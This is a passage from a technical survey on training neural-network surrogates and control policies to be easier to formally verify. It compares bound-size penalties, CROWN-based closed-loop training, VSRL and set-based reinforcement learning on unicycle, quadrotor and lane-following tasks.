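The product lu is negative only if the neuron is undecided, so the penalty is close to 1 for a clearly undecided neuron and close to −1 for a clearly decided one. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) reports that adding this penalty to adversarial training made exact verification considerably faster.

Tsay studied networks that stand in for a slow or unknown function inside an optimisation problem. An exact solver then looks for the input that gives the network's lowest output. This is close to exact verification, where the question is whether the lowest output stays above a safety limit. The solver needs one yes-or-no variable for every undecided neuron, and it uses the triangle relaxation to rule out parts of the search. Tsay tested three penalties:

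- **Bound width:** the average of u − l over all hidden neurons, with l and u from IBP. This is a bound-size penalty applied inside the network.
- **Distance to a decision:** the smaller of |l| and u for an undecided neuron, and zero for a decided one.
- **Relaxation gap:** the difference between the network's true output at a training point and the lowest output that the relaxation allows there. Calculating it means solving a linear program during training.

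The gradient of the gap comes from the linear program's dual variables, which measure how much the optimum would change if each constraint shifted slightly. Tsay's calculation treats the limits l and u as fixed, so it ignores how the weights affect them. The bound-width penalty approximately makes up for this.

The hardest test used a function with five inputs and a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows the results for the weakest setting of each penalty.

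| Penalty | Undecided neurons (of 250) | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | over 1,800 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 247 | over 1,800 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 204 | 1,042 |
| Distance to a decision | 108 | 26 |
| Relaxation gap | 250 | 21 |
| Bound width | 94 | 3.8 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 88 | 0.5 |

The relaxation-gap penalty nearly eliminated the gap but left every neuron undecided, so the solver still had to search through many cases. The bound-width penalty left few neurons undecided. Using both penalties reduced the solver's time from more than half an hour to half a second.

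The penalty by Xiao and colleagues failed here, probably because the tanh function in its formula is almost flat when its argument is far from zero. For a neuron with limits of −2 and 5, the slope of tanh is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the penalty hardly changes the weights. The distance-to-a-decision penalty has a constant slope in the nearer limit, however wide the interval is.

On three functions with two inputs, the bound-width penalty roughly doubled the training time of the five-layer networks, and the penalties that solve linear programs multiplied it by 5 to 11. Weak penalties did not reduce accuracy. At the weakest setting, the average squared error was 22 per cent lower with the bound-width penalty than with no penalty, and 11 per cent lower with the combination. At a setting 100 times as strong, the error was 11 times as high with the bound-width penalty as with no penalty, and 43 times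 as high with the combination.

The networks in these tests resemble control policies more than image classifiers do. They have two or five inputs and a continuous output, and the bounds cover the whole input region instead of a small box around each training point. But the solver evaluates each network only once, with no dynamics.

### What does not carry over to policies

For a classifier, the designer chooses the input box, and its size stays fixed during training. In a closed loop, the policy helps determine its own later inputs, so changing the weights changes the bounds on the action, the states the system can reach, and the box from which the verifier starts the next step. None of the experiments on stand-alone networks includes this feedback.

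A loose bound also matters less when proving a label than when proving a trajectory. If the wrong class always scores at least 3 points below the correct one, a bound that is 2 points too high still proves the label, and the excess has no further effect. Tsay notes that a network with a continuous output has no such margin between classes. When a policy sets a vehicle's turning rate, any excess in the bound widens the computed range of headings at the next step, which in turn widens the range of later positions.

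It is doubtful that moderate tightness, which works well for classifiers, is enough for a policy, because looseness can compound over the steps of a loop. Suppose each step leaves the true set the same size but widens the computed box by the same factor. With the tightness of 0.977 that IBP training reached at 8/255, the box would be 1.7 times too wide after 24 steps. With the 0.182 that SABR reached at 2/255, it would be 30 times too wide after two.

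## Simulated control with a penalty on the size of the bounds

A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so researchers have run a verifier on the whole closed loop during training. They add a penalty to the loss when the sets the verifier computes are too large or overlap an obstacle.

### Early methods

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, used IBP to train a neural network to control a rectangular robot in a workspace with two rooms and a corridor. The robot's state is its position and heading. They first trained the network to imitate 500 collision-free paths from a planning algorithm. They then covered the collision-free states with between 1,000 and 7,000 boxes, called cells, and for each cell bounded where the robot could be one step after starting anywhere in it.

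For each of these next-step boxes, the penalty compares the whole box with the part of it that is safe:

V = (volume of the box)^(1/3) − (volume of its safe part)^(1/3)

V is zero if the whole box is safe. The loss includes the sum of V² over all cells, with a weight that rises from zero over 50 rounds of retraining. If every V reached zero, a robot that started in a safe cell would stay safe forever.

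Retraining reduced the volume of the computed sets outside the safe region by 85, 54 and 31 per cent for the three controllers in the experiment, but did not eliminate it for any of them. It also raised the loss on the original task by 6 to 7 per cent. The remaining unsafe volume limits how badly the controller can fail, which is the "grace" in the title. The three runs differed in network, cell size or penalty weight, so they do not show which of these mattered most.

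The method also could not produce a next-step box narrower than the cell, whatever the policy, because it computed each box by adding a range of movements to the cell. Training could still move the boxes away from the walls.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, bounded whole trajectories. For neural-network controllers they used ReachNN, a verifier that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error bound. Because they had no formula for the gradient of its output, they estimated the gradient numerically. They shifted the weights θ by an amount p in each direction, ran the verifier on both versions, and calculated

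(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

Here d measures how far the computed set is from the unsafe region or the goal. If the set overlaps the unsafe region, d is minus the size of the overlap.

On a nonlinear oscillator, this method produced verified controllers, each with only two hidden neurons, after an average of 55 to 65 updates. Verification returned "unknown" for a controller trained by reinforcement learning without a verifier. Wang and colleagues attribute this verdict to loose bounds, but the controller also missed the goal in 21 per cent of simulated runs, so no sound verifier could have proved that it met the specification.

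The method failed when Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for cruise control over 75 steps. The car had to brake to avoid the vehicle in front and then accelerate, which required a controller whose output changed sharply with the state. ReachNN's bounds can be very loose for such controllers. When they are this loose, changing the weights may not change the computed set at all, so the estimated gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

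They also compared a tighter and a looser setting of the verifier on the oscillator. The tighter one needed about 40 updates of 115 seconds each and the looser one about 55 updates of 86 seconds, so the total times were almost the same, at 77 and 79 minutes. The extra tightness did not harm training here, although it often did for image classifiers. However, this was one comparison on a very small network.

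### Taking gradients through CROWN

Numerical gradients take more computation as the policy grows. The unicycle policy of Chaudhury and colleagues has hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, with a total of 1,170 weights and biases. Estimating the effect of each one separately would take two verifier runs per parameter, or 2,340 per update. Shifting them all at once takes only two runs but gives a much noisier estimate.

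Chaudhury and colleagues used CROWN instead. Because its bounds are differentiable, a single backward pass gives all 1,170 slopes. On the oscillator, this reduced the training time from 188 to 45 seconds. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the initial box, use CROWN to bound one step of the closed loop, draw a box around the result, and repeat until the last step.
2. Compute the loss from the boxes.
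3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights.
4. Update the weights.

CROWN bounds the policy and the dynamics together within each step, but drawing a new box after each step still causes wrapping.

The gradient includes the weights' effect on every earlier box. Suppose the next state is x + u and the policy is u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1. Bounding x and u together gives the exact result, in which each step multiplies the half-width by 1 − k. A half-width that starts at 1 is therefore (1 − k)³ after three steps. At k = 0.5, its derivative with respect to k is −0.75, and each step contributes −0.25.

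Write lo(t) and hi(t) for the lower and upper limits of the box at step t, and g for the centre of the goal. The loss is a weighted sum of several terms. The goal term is the distance from the centre of each box to the goal:

L_goal = Σₜ ‖(lo(t) + hi(t))/2 − g‖

The volume term is a bound-size penalty. It multiplies the widths of the box in all the state variables, then adds the products over time:

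L_vol = Σₜ Πᵢ (hiᵢ(t) − loᵢ(t))

The overlap term measures how much of each box lies inside a region that extends 0.5 to either side of a given centre. For the goal region, it is

L_overlap = Σₜ Πᵢ max(0, min(hiᵢ(t), gᵢ + 0.5) − max(loᵢ(t), gᵢ − 0.5))

The same formula applies to an obstacle, with the obstacle's centre in place of g. Training minimises the loss, so overlap with the goal needs a negative weight and overlap with an obstacle needs a positive one. The signs printed in the paper are inconsistent between experiments. Those for the main obstacle test would reward collisions, which doesn't fit the trained policy's behaviour, so they are probably a misprint.

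The invariance term compares consecutive boxes from a chosen step t* onwards:

L_inv = Σₜ ‖hi(t+1) − hi(t)‖ + ‖lo(t+1) − lo(t)‖, for t ≥ t*

The overlap term has no gradient if a box misses the region completely or contains all of it, because the overlap is constant in both cases. It therefore cannot guide the optimiser when a very loose box contains a whole obstacle. The volume term still has a gradient in this case, and can shrink the box until the overlap term becomes useful. The numerical method failed on cruise control for a similar reason, but it had no separate penalty on the size of the set.

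### Avoiding obstacles with a unicycle

In the main test, the unicycle has 24 steps to reach the goal without hitting either of two obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues compared three policies. They trained a neural network with numerical gradients, and its behaviour was sensitive to the initial state. They then used CROWN to train an affine policy and another neural network.

The affine policy is the one from the second section. Its sampled trajectories missed both obstacles, but its CROWN bounds overlapped one. A verifier that uses more computation might have been able to prove it safe. The policy has eight parameters because its speed and turning rate are each a weighted sum of the three state variables plus a constant. Its trajectories continued past the goal.

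The neural network trained with CROWN reached the goal, and its bounds missed both obstacles. The affine policy had the same loss and verifier, so the neural policy's greater flexibility explains the different result. That flexibility could have kept the boxes small or allowed a route further from the obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues describe the bounds as sufficiently tight, but they don't report the tightness or the clearance for either policy.

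### Changing the weight of the volume term

In a separate unicycle test with a different start and goal, Chaudhury and colleagues isolated the effect of the volume term by training one policy with a volume weight of 4 and another with a weight of 0.05. The sampled trajectories of the two policies were almost identical, but the CROWN bounds were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight.

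This is the paper's most direct evidence that training can reduce looseness without changing what the system does. But the evidence is a pair of plots. Chaudhury and colleagues give no ratio between the volumes and show only one policy for each weight, so the size of the effect and its variation between training runs are unknown.

The loss in this test had no obstacle term, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger weight turned a failed safety proof into a successful one. Chaudhury and colleagues also say that getting equally tight bounds for the policy with the smaller weight would take much more computation. They did not measure this, but it is plausible given the verifier benchmarks.

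### Proving that the unicycle stays near the goal

Bounds over 24 or 40 steps don't rule out a later collision, so the invariance term encourages the boxes to stop changing near the end of the trajectory. If the box at one step lies inside the box at the step before, the system can never leave the earlier box.

In the test, the vehicle starts with its first coordinate between 0 and 1, its second between 9 and 10, and its heading between 0 and 30 degrees. The goal is at (12, 0). Chaudhury and colleagues set t* to 22 and the invariance weight to 100, and trained with a 40-step horizon for 16,400 iterations. After training, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the box at step 22 is invariant.

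The invariant box runs from 8.417 to 13.911 in the first coordinate and from −0.553 to 0.458 in the second. It is about 5.5 times as long as the goal region, which is 1 wide in each direction. The proof shows that the vehicle stays in a strip around the goal, but not that it stays in the goal. The strip is well clear of both obstacles in the test, so if the first 22 boxes also miss them, the vehicle is safe at every later step.

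The invariance term only approximates the condition that the proof needs. A box that drifts by 0.01 at each step has a low penalty, but never lies inside the previous box. A box that halves in size around a fixed centre satisfies the condition and has a much higher penalty. A more direct penalty would be

max(0, hi(t+1) − hi(t)) + max(0, lo(t) − lo(t+1))

added over the state variables. It is zero exactly when the new box lies inside the old one.

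### A quadrotor with six state variables

The largest test used a simplified quadrotor whose state is a position and a velocity in each of three directions. The policy sets three accelerations and has hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons. Every state variable starts anywhere in an interval of width 1, and the goal is at (3, 3, 3). The two obstacles are spheres with radii of 0.5 and 0.3.

For this test, Chaudhury and colleagues replaced the overlap penalty on obstacles with two terms based on distance. Let D be the distance from an obstacle's centre to the nearest point of the box, and r the obstacle's radius. The penalties are

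max(0, r − D)² and max(0, r + 1 − D)²

The first penalty applies only when the box enters the obstacle. The second starts 1 unit from the obstacle, so it has a gradient before a collision. Both lose their gradient if the box contains the obstacle's centre, because D is then zero whichever way the box moves. There is also a small penalty on velocity.

After 3,000 iterations, the CROWN bounds did not overlap either obstacle at any of the 20 steps, and the sampled trajectories reached the goal. The initial positions varied far more than in the quadrotor test by Entesari and Fazlyab, which needed more than three minutes of branch-and-bound. But the systems and policies differed, so this doesn't measure the benefit of training. Chaudhury and colleagues expect their method to reduce the need to split the initial set, but left the comparison for future work.

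The test is better evidence that the method can handle six dimensions than that it can handle strongly nonlinear dynamics. At a speed of 1 in every direction, drag changes each acceleration by only 0.01, and the coupling between directions changes it by only 0.005. Without these terms, the quadrotor would be three independent point masses, and the policy would be the only nonlinear part of the loop.

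Even a point mass limits what training can achieve if the verifier redraws the box at every step. Ignore drag and coupling, and suppose the policy sets the acceleration in one direction to −p − 2.5v, where p is the distance from the goal and v is the velocity. With the quadrotor's time step of 0.4, the loop is

p(t+1) = 0.92p(t) + 0.2v(t)

v(t+1) = −0.4p(t)

The true state eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.82 per step, but the redrawn boxes do not shrink to zero because the box calculation ignores the minus sign. Starting from half-widths of 0.5, they settle at 0.556 for position and 0.222 for velocity.

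As with the point mass in the third section, other linear policies also fail to shrink the boxes to a point if the acceleration in each direction depends only on the position and velocity in that direction. Stronger control can only make the boxes settle at a smaller size.

### What a smaller bound means

Let B be the volume of the computed box and S the volume of the smallest box around the true reachable set. Then

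log B = log S + log(B/S)

The ratio B/S is the inverse of tightness, so the second term measures looseness. If training reduces B by a factor of 8 and S by a factor of 2, tightness improves by a factor of 4.

A smaller S makes the system's future more predictable whichever verifier is used, while a smaller B/S only makes the proof easier for the verifier being used or for others that lose precision in the same way. By step 6 of the earlier rotation example, turning by 15° instead of 45° had changed only B/S, since the true half-width was the same for both policies. In the test with volume weights of 4 and 0.05, the sampled sets were also nearly the same, which suggests most of the difference was in B/S.

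The two terms often decrease together. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the verifier is less conservative when smaller sets pass through the network.

The penalty can also reduce B while increasing S. Take the loop x + u with u = −kx again, but suppose the verifier bounds x and u separately. Each step then multiplies the width of the computed interval by 1 + k, although the true factor is 1 − k. After one step from an interval of width 1, the two quantities are:

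| Policy | True width S | Computed width B | log S | log(B/S) | log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bound-size penalty would train this policy to do nothing. This would make the bound exact but double the width of the true set. With a verifier that bounds x and u together, the same penalty would push k towards 1, the value that brings every state to zero in one step. Bounding the policy and the dynamics together therefore matters during training as well as in the final proof.

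Measuring size with upright boxes also favours some directions of travel. Suppose the unicycle starts at a known point and moves 1 unit forward, but its heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians either way, so its possible positions form an arc. If it travels along a coordinate axis, the smallest box around the arc has an area of 0.001. If it travels at 45° to the axes, the area is 0.02, although the arc has the same length. The volume term counts this factor of 20 as a change in S, which gives the policy an incentive to travel parallel to an axis.

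To find out which term has changed, researchers need an estimate of S. Shen and Chou simulated 64 starting points from each initial set and measured the smallest box around the resulting states at each step. Such an estimate is usually too small because the samples miss the extremes, and this makes the verifier seem looser than it is. In a 12-dimensional box, for example, the smallest box around 64 uniformly distributed samples covers only 69 per cent of the volume on average, so an exact bound would appear about 1.5 times too large.

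### Choosing a formula for size

Chaudhury and colleagues multiply the widths of the box, but other studies use different formulas. The choice of formula affects which widths the optimiser reduces. The table gives the slope of several penalties with respect to each width, for a box 2 metres wide in position and 0.01 radians wide in heading. A larger slope means that the penalty falls more when that width shrinks by a given small amount.

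| Penalty | Formula | Slope for w₁ = 2 | Slope for w₂ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of widths | w₁w₂ | 0.01 | 2 |
| Root of the product | √(w₁w₂) | 0.035 | 7.1 |
| Log of summed widths | ln(1 + w₁ + w₂) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum of log widths | ln w₁ + ln w₂ | 0.5 | 100 |
| Hinge with a limit of 1 | max(0, w₁ − 1) + max(0, w₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 |

When the penalty is the product of the widths, its slope with respect to one width is the product of all the others. If the heading is almost certain, the penalty does almost nothing to reduce the range of positions, however large it is. The penalty can also be low when the dimension that matters for safety is wide. In the point-mass calculation above, the quadrotor's six-dimensional volume falls to 12 per cent of its initial value because the velocity ranges shrink, even though every position range grows by 11 per cent.

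The volume can also vary greatly over time. If each of six widths grows by 10 per cent per step, the volume is about 90,000 times larger after 20 steps. The last few boxes then dominate the gradient, although a collision may be more likely earlier.

**Root of the product.** Vlantis and colleagues took the cube root of the volume of a three-dimensional box to stop the penalty from vanishing too fast when only one width is small. In the table, the root raises the slope for position from 0.01 to 0.035, but the slope for heading also rises and remains 200 times as large. For a single box, the root changes the strength of the penalty but not the balance between the widths.

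They also multiplied the widths by scaling factors, because position is in metres and heading in radians, and write that these factors allow different weights for different dimensions. But the volume is the product of the widths, so the factors only multiply it by a constant. A change of units does the same. Measuring heading in degrees instead of radians makes the volume 57 times as large, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty's weight by 57.

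Shen and Chou add the widths over all state variables and time steps, then take log(1 + total). This penalty pushes equally on every width, so a very narrow range in one variable does not make the penalty small when the range in another is wide. The logarithm keeps a few huge sets from dominating training. Its slope at a total of 10,000 is about a thousandth of its slope at a total of 10.

The units affect how much each variable's uncertainty adds to the total. If the heading is in degrees, one radian of uncertainty adds as much as 57 metres of uncertainty in position. A designer therefore has to scale the variables according to how much each one matters.

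Shen and Chou also change the training problem gradually. They begin with one-step predictions and lengthen the horizon, because long horizons can produce very large sets early in training. Over the same period, they reduce the initial uncertainty from a large value to the target. Certified training for classifiers, by contrast, usually starts with a box of zero width and widens it.

**Sum of log widths.** Wendl and colleagues use zonotopes in reinforcement learning. If the columns of a matrix G contain the zonotope's directions, its width in each dimension is the corresponding entry of

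2|G|1

where 1 is a vector of ones. They penalise the logarithm of this width, and describe the width as a substitute for volume that is easier to compute. Adding the logarithms over all dimensions gives the log volume of the smallest box around the zonotope.

Changing units adds a constant to this penalty and doesn't affect its gradient. Halving any width reduces the penalty by the same amount, whether the width is 2 or 0.01. But the penalty has no lower limit, so it continues to reward smaller sets long after they are small enough to prove safety. Wendl and colleagues apply it to the policy's possible actions and to the estimated reward, not directly to the states the system can reach over many steps.

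A hinge penalty on the width of the bounds is zero up to a limit and increases beyond it. This suits a safety proof, which needs the bounds to fit between the obstacles but gains nothing from making them smaller. The designer can also set separate limits for position, velocity and heading. However, width alone does not measure how close the bounds are to an obstacle, so the loss also needs a term for their position.

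Shen and Chou add a hinge penalty to the objective they minimize when planning the robot's actions. The penalty is a constant times max(0, −G), where G is negative if the computed set violates a requirement. If G is a width limit minus the computed width, the penalty is the hinge in the table. G can also encode the requirement to avoid a collision.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, apply a similar idea to sampled states. They first compute a sequence of sets from which some permitted action can always move the system safely into the next set. They then train a network to choose such actions. If d is the distance from the centre of the next set, scaled so that d ≤ 1 guarantees that the state is inside, the penalty is

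d + 0.1 exp(max(0, d − 1))

Its slope is 1 up to this limit. Beyond the limit, the slope is at least 1.1 and grows exponentially. In each of three tests with a simulated car, all 1,000 trajectories avoided the obstacles and reached the target. But the training used only 70 sampled states per step, and Xu and colleagues state that the controller has no formal safety guarantee. They give a statistical guarantee instead because they consider reachability tools impractical for systems with many dimensions or long horizons.

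### The final proof

All these losses are soft penalties, so an optimiser can leave a small overlap with an obstacle if that sufficiently reduces another term, such as the distance to the goal. Increasing the obstacle weight makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If training ends without a proof, Chaudhury and colleagues suggest bounding several steps together or training separate policies for different parts of the initial set.

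Even when the loss is low, the actual boxes therefore need to be checked. The check has to use the final weights, because each set of boxes applies only to the weights that produced it, and a training update changes those weights. For the small policies in these experiments, this requires only one more pass of CROWN.

Because of this check, the bounds used during training do not have to be sound, as with SABR and MTL-IBP. Rober (2025) makes this point in the thesis proposal *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*. In an early test, a simulation-guided method computed approximate reachable sets in 0.33 seconds, and they looked similar to sound ones that took 31.8 seconds. At that speed, training could use approximations of the tighter multi-step bounds instead of redrawing a box at every step.

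The disadvantage is that training may then reduce the wrong quantity. Approximate sets that follow the true states closely contain little of a relaxed verifier's looseness, so penalising their size mainly reduces log S and may leave the policy too hard for a cheap verifier to prove safe. CROWN's boxes include the looseness of a final check with CROWN, and their gradient can reduce it. Rober describes efficient training with a verifier in the loop as an open problem when the safe region is not convex, which is usual when there are obstacles.

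It is also unclear how well the method works for larger policies. The unicycle network has 64 hidden neurons and the quadrotor network has 96. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability bounds become highly conservative as networks grow, which limits this kind of verification to controllers with hundreds of neurons. That limit comes from work on verifying networks after training. A volume penalty might raise it, but Chaudhury and colleagues did not vary the size of the network.

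## Reinforcement learning that combines reward with verified bounds

In the experiments above, the designer wrote the goal directly into the loss as the distance from each box to a target. Many control tasks instead define success by a reward, a number given after every action. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. If the policy must also be provably safe, training also needs a signal from a verifier.

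### Adding a verifier's bounds to the reward

The standard objective is the expected discounted reward

J = E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training algorithms estimate J from sampled trajectories. A combined method minimises

−J + λL

where L is a loss computed from the verifier's bounds and λ is its weight.

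Average reward barely reflects rare failures, even when each one carries a large penalty. If a crash has a penalty of 1,000 points but only one start in a million leads to it, it lowers the average reward by 0.001. The bounds cover every start, including that one, so L accounts for the crash without averaging it over all starts.

The designer can fix λ in advance, or set a limit on L and let the algorithm adjust λ, raising it while L is above the limit and lowering it while L is below. In the second case, λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

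### Training the bounds to clear the unsafe set

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, wanted policies with a high reward, no failures in sampled episodes of 500 steps, and a proof of safety for the first K steps. The loss in their method, VSRL, has a term for each of these goals. For the third term, the α,β-CROWN toolbox bounds the states the system can reach k steps after starting anywhere in a small region of the initial set. This term penalises any overlap between the bound and the unsafe states.

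The model of the dynamics is itself a small ReLU network, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons depending on the task. Several steps of the closed loop therefore form one deep ReLU network, which the toolbox can bound directly. The proof applies to this network, not to the vehicle's original equations.

This loss is zero whenever the bound lies outside the unsafe set, however loose the bound is. Suppose positions above 1 are unsafe and the bound runs from 0.2 to 1.1. Training can remove the overlap by narrowing the bound or by shifting it down by 0.15. The shifted bound is as loose as before, but its loss is zero. A penalty on the bound's volume would keep shrinking it.

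Wu and colleagues begin training with a short horizon and lengthen it in stages. A proof for K steps also requires safety at every earlier step, but an update that fixes step 20 can break step 10. They therefore store the regions whose bounds violated safety or came close to it, and keep training on them as the horizon grows.

Long horizons also use a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through every step. VSRL divides the horizon into intervals, draws a box at the end of each one, and starts the next interval from that box. The gradient passes back only through the last interval. This reduced the time for 20 training passes on one region from 186 to 25 seconds for a 20-step horizon in a lane-following task, and from 404 to 50 seconds for eight steps of a 12-dimensional quadrotor.

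The shortcut has two drawbacks. Each new box can cause wrapping, and the gradient ignores how the weights affect the earlier intervals. In the one-variable example from the previous section, all three steps contribute equally to the derivative, so keeping only the last one gives a derivative with the right sign but a third of the correct size. In other systems, a change that narrows the last few boxes could widen earlier ones. The memory of difficult regions partly protects against this.

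If one policy can't be verified from the whole initial set, VSRL trains several. It stores the regions where the first policy is provably safe and groups the rest by the constraint the policy may violate when it starts there, such as avoiding a particular obstacle. It then trains a copy of the policy for each group and repeats this until every region has a verified policy. At run time, the system looks up the region that contains its starting state and uses the matching policy.

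Lane following needed only one policy. A single policy covered 99.0 per cent of regions in a task with a car and moving obstacles, about 97 per cent in two tasks with a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and 74.7 per cent for the 12-dimensional quadrotor. Coverage reached 100 per cent with two to four policies for the car and the planar quadrotor, and with multiple policies for the 12-dimensional quadrotor.

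The final proof still uses branch-and-bound on the initial set, with a limit on how small the cells can get. If that limit is the width of a cell, lane following has at most 12,800 cells, which is easy to check. The planar quadrotor has up to 84 million. The 12-dimensional quadrotor has about 10¹⁶, so the verifier can split only a tiny part of its initial set down to the limit. VSRL makes policies easier to verify, but a single pass of relaxed bounds might not be enough to prove them safe.

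### How much of the gap is looseness

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with five other reinforcement-learning methods, which discourage unsafe behaviour in various ways but do not train on sound bounds. For each policy, they measured the share of regions that a verifier proved safe for K steps and the share in which no sampled start failed. They sampled ten million starts per policy.

| Task | K | Baselines: regions safe in tests (%) | Baselines: regions proved safe (%) | Longest verified horizon of any baseline | Verified horizon of VSRL |
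|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 99.9 | 88.5–99.8 | 8 | 80 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 50 | 87.8–94.2 | 72.0–82.6 | 13 | 50 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 83.4–99.9 | 0–60.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 99.1–99.6 | 0–57.1 | 8 | 50 |
| 12-dimensional quadrotor | 15 | 63.6–89.4 | 0–41.1 | 4 | 15 |

The verified horizons make the difference look larger than it is for most starting states. In lane following, the RESPO baseline was provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of regions, but its verified horizon was only seven steps because one unproved region ends the horizon for the whole initial set.

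Some proofs failed because the policies were actually unsafe. The percentages are rounded down, so a figure of 99.9 means that sampling found at least one failure. Every baseline scored below 100 in every task, so no sound verifier could have proved any of them safe for K steps from the whole initial set. The difference between 8 and 80 steps in lane following therefore cannot be attributed to loose bounds alone. A tighter verifier might have extended the baselines' horizons beyond eight steps, but only until the first real failure, which may have come at any step up to the 80th.

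The shares of regions separate danger from looseness better. Subtracting them leaves the regions where the verifier found no proof and sampling found no failure:

| Task | Baseline | Proved safe (%) | Failure found (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | PPO-PID | 88.5 | up to 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Car, moving obstacles | CAP | 73.3 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | PPO-Lag | 0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
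| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | CAP | 57.1 | 0.8 | 42.1 |
| 12-dimensional quadrotor | PPO-PID | 0 | 10.6 | 89.4 |

Real failures account for about two-fifths of the unproved regions for the car, but almost none for the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles. None of the nearly ten million starts sampled in PPO-Lag's undecided regions led to a failure. If the samples were uniform and more than about one start in three million were dangerous, sampling would probably have found one. Some of these regions may still contain rare failures, but loose bounds are the more likely reason most of them are undecided.

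The two baselines for that quadrotor task also show how much the looseness of the bounds depends on the policy. PPO-Lag was slightly safer than CAP in tests, but over 50 steps the verifier proved CAP safe in more than half the regions and PPO-Lag safe in none. Neither policy was trained to be verifiable, so the difference was accidental.

VSRL was provably safe from every region in all five tasks, and its sampled trajectories had no failures over 500 steps. These results don't show whether VSRL had tighter bounds than the baselines or kept further from the obstacles. They also don't separate the effect of the overlap loss from that of the growing horizon, because the two follow-up tests removed only the division into intervals and the extra policies.

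The verified horizons are short in real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. In one second, the fastest moving obstacle in the planar quadrotor task travels only 0.03 units, less than a third of its own width. A policy that is safe for one second also may not stay safe for the next nine. With fixed obstacles, a baseline called MBPPO was safe in 99.9 per cent of regions over 50 steps but in only 84.5 per cent over 500. For VSRL, the only evidence of safety beyond step 50 comes from sampling.

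### Set-based training

VSRL gives no incentive to shrink the bounds further once they no longer overlap the unsafe set. A related line of work uses zonotopes and penalises the size of the bounds directly. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) introduced the idea for classifiers. Set-based training computes a separate gradient for each possible output, whereas IBP training and SABR compute one gradient from the worst output within their bounds.

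Take a single output with centre c and two generators, 0.3 and −0.1. The generators are the zonotope's directions, so the output can be anywhere within 0.4 of c, and the diameter of the set is 0.8. The penalty is the logarithm of the diameter. Its slope is 2.5 for the first generator and −2.5 for the second, because

d ln(2(|g₁| + |g₂|)) / dgᵢ = sign(gᵢ) / (|g₁| + |g₂|)

A gradient step of size 0.01 on the generators would change them to 0.275 and −0.075, reducing the diameter to 0.7. Each end of the set would move 0.05 towards the centre, which would stay where it is. A separate accuracy term moves the centre towards its target. In actual training, the algorithm passes these gradients back through the network and updates the weights, not the generators.

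Koller and colleagues aimed for networks that, unlike SABR's, a polynomial-time verifier can check without splitting the problem.

Wendl and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning with two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. In ordinary training, the algorithm adjusts the actor to shift its actions in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

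The uncertainty in this work comes from the sensors. Each measured state variable may be wrong by up to ε, and training handles this as follows:

1. Enclose every possible measurement of the current state in a zonotope.
2. Pass the zonotope through the actor to get a set of possible actions.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of the set, and store the set with the reward and the next state.
4. Pass the states and actions through the critic to get a set of reward estimates.
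5. Update both networks.

The critic's loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(diameter)

where c is the centre of its output set, y is the target estimate and η is a weight. For the actor, the ordinary policy gradient moves the centre of the action set, and the penalty shrinks the set around it. A second weight, ω, divides the actor's penalty between the diameter of the action set (ω = 1) and the diameter of the critic's output (ω = 0). In the second case, uncertainty about an action matters only as far as it changes the estimated reward.

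A simpler version uses sets only in the actor. It took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm on three small tasks, while the version with sets in both networks took 4 to 5 times as long.

These sets cover one decision at a time, so they don't capture how uncertainty grows over many steps. The critic's estimate includes later rewards, but it is a learned approximation, not a sound bound.

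Wendl and colleagues evaluated the trained policies by using the CORA toolbox to bound the whole closed loop and calculating the lowest reward that any permitted sensor error could cause. The reward at each step was the negative of a weighted distance from the target state. If the centre of the reachable set is 0.2 from the target and the set is 0.6 wide, the worst state is 0.5 away. A higher guaranteed reward can therefore result from either a smaller true set or a tighter bound.

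The main comparison used a quadrotor that moves only up and down, an inverted pendulum, and a unicycle that must drive around a square obstacle. The policies had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and each result is an average over five training runs. CORA could verify the set-based policies for sensor errors up to nine times as large as for the other policies. On the quadrotor, the set-based policy was still verifiably stable with an error of 0.15, although it was trained with an error of 0.1.

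Adversarial training improved policies' performance under the attack used in training, but their guaranteed reward was no higher than that of ordinary policies. De Palma's adversarially trained image classifiers were likewise robust to attacks but hard to certify.

The next table gives the time in seconds that four verifiers took on the unicycle task.

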